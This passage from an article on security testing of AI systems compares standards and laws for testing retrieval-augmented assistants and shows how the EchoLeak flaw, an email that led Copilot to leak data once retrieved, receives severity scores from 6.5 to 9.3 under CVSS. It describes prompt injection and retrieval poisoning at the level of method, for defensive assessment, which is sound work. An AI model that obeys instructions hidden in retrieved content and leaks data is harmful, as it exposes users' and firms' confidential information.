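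Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, but those tests can't show whether a firm using one of these models copied its folder permissions correctly.

| Document | Force | What it asks for or offers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Binding where EU law covers the personal data | Regular testing of security measures |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Binding for high-risk systems, with duties that take effect in stages | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
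| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard | Security tests by the developer before release and by the operator before deployment |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Voluntary, and a draft in 2025 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | Voluntary for private firms, and at the proposal stage in 2025 | Selections from NIST's general catalogue of security controls for particular uses of AI |
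| OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard | Voluntary, and a draft in 2025 | Individual requirements that a tester can verify |

OWASP's verification standard is the most specific of these on retrieval, because its draft has a chapter on memory, embeddings and vector databases. A tester can record whether the system meets each requirement, such as access control on an index. The ETSI standard covers AI systems in general and recommends independent testers with relevant skills, who would have helped the firm if its own staff had tried only prompts.

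A contract can make a voluntary standard binding, so a customer who writes ETSI EN 304 223 into a purchase agreement can insist on the tests it requires. Under the AI Act, following a European standard on AI security creates a presumption that a system complies only if the European Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

### One flaw, four severity scores

After a test, the system's owner has to decide which flaws to fix first. Most security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. The questions include how difficult the attack is, whether it requires a user to do something, and how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

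Microsoft and NIST gave EchoLeak 9.3 and 7.5, partly because they disagreed on whether it crossed into another security authority. Both treated the attack as needing no action by a user. Yet the email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question that retrieved it, and another assessor could reasonably count that as user interaction. Changing only that answer in the CVSS 3.1 formula gives two more scores:

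| Assessment of EchoLeak | User action not required | User action required |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses into another authority, with a small effect on integrity (Microsoft) | 9.3, critical | 8.2, high |
| Stays within one authority, with no effect on integrity (NIST) | 7.5, high | 6.5, medium |

The same email could therefore be rated critical or medium, and a team that fixes critical flaws within days might leave a medium one for months.

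CVSS 4.0 removes some of this ambiguity. It scores harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems, and it distinguishes passive user actions, such as opening a page, from active ones. Asking Copilot an ordinary question seems closer to passive. CVSS 4.0 still has no metric for an attack's success rate. An assessor can record that an attack may need several attempts, but an injection that works one time in three can get the same score as one that works one time in 3,000.

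OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds questions about properties of AI agents such as autonomy, tools and memory. *OWASP*, an unofficial profile of the foundation, dates version 0.8 to March 2026 and describes it as an extension of CVSS 4.0. Suppose the EchoLeak email reaches two assistants, one that only writes answers and one that also sends emails and remembers earlier conversations. If it leaks the same data from both, CVSS gives the flaw the same base score, but AIVSS is designed to rate it higher in the second, where the attacker could do more.

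That distinction matters to an owner, but people still have to judge how autonomous an assistant is, and two assessors may disagree about that, as they did about EchoLeak's boundary. AIVSS is also still below version 1.0, so its rules may change. The 2026 Top 10 maps its risks to AIVSS and eight other frameworks, so more teams are likely to use AIVSS before its rules are final. A test report should give the answers behind each score, the version of the scoring system, and the measured success rate.

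### How much of the work is new?

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that application security teams have used most of the controls on the list for twenty years, including minimal permissions, short-lived credentials, spending limits and human approval of irreversible actions. Mend.io sells security software, but the Lilli breach and the exposed databases support this part of its argument.

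Mend.io recommends retesting a repair by checking whether the vulnerable path still exists, rather than whether the original attack still works. A tester who followed that rule on the firm's wiki would have kept the retrieval flaw listed as unresolved even after the newer model gave fewer false answers.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that inspection can work for agents as it does for conventional software. He told ReversingLabs that conventional software is a fixed object that a reviewer can examine and approve, whereas an agent generates its behaviour anew each time it runs. He wants systems that detect failures quickly and adapt, with fewer approval gates. For a RAG system that only answers questions, his objection applies less to the index, permissions and outgoing connections, which can all be inspected, than to the answers themselves. Approval gates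 would also be the only protection against some irreversible actions, such as a payment, because detecting the failure afterwards may be too late.

Wilson recalled that when the list began three years ago, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

Research, practitioner votes and incident records also point to different priorities. Poisoning is the largest topic in the academic literature on RAG security, but practitioners voted for prompt injection, and misinformation ranked near the top of the incident record. Each source has its own bias. Poisoning is convenient to study on public datasets, voters remember the attacks they spend their time on, and incident databases contain only what people notice and publish.

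Security testing of AI systems is immature mainly in how it measures and compares results. Established tests can find an open database, an excessive permission or an unsafe link using clear criteria. But there is no agreed standard for how many successful injections are too many, how far a stored vector may differ from its text, or whether a poisoning rate measured on public questions applies to a company's private files. OWASP's AI Exchange leaves most of these numbers to the tester, and the AI Act leaves its thresholds to the provider. Two suppliers can therefore follow the same guidance, run different numbers of attacks with different goals, and both report that a system passed.

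A buyer can reduce that problem by putting the choices in the contract. For the firm's assistant, the contract could require that a sales account retrieve no finance chunks in 200 queries, name the attacks and the number of attempts for the injection tests, and set a maximum attack success rate for each type of harm. It could also require the supplier to list every untested route. The thresholds might still be wrong, but competing suppliers would be quoting for the same test.
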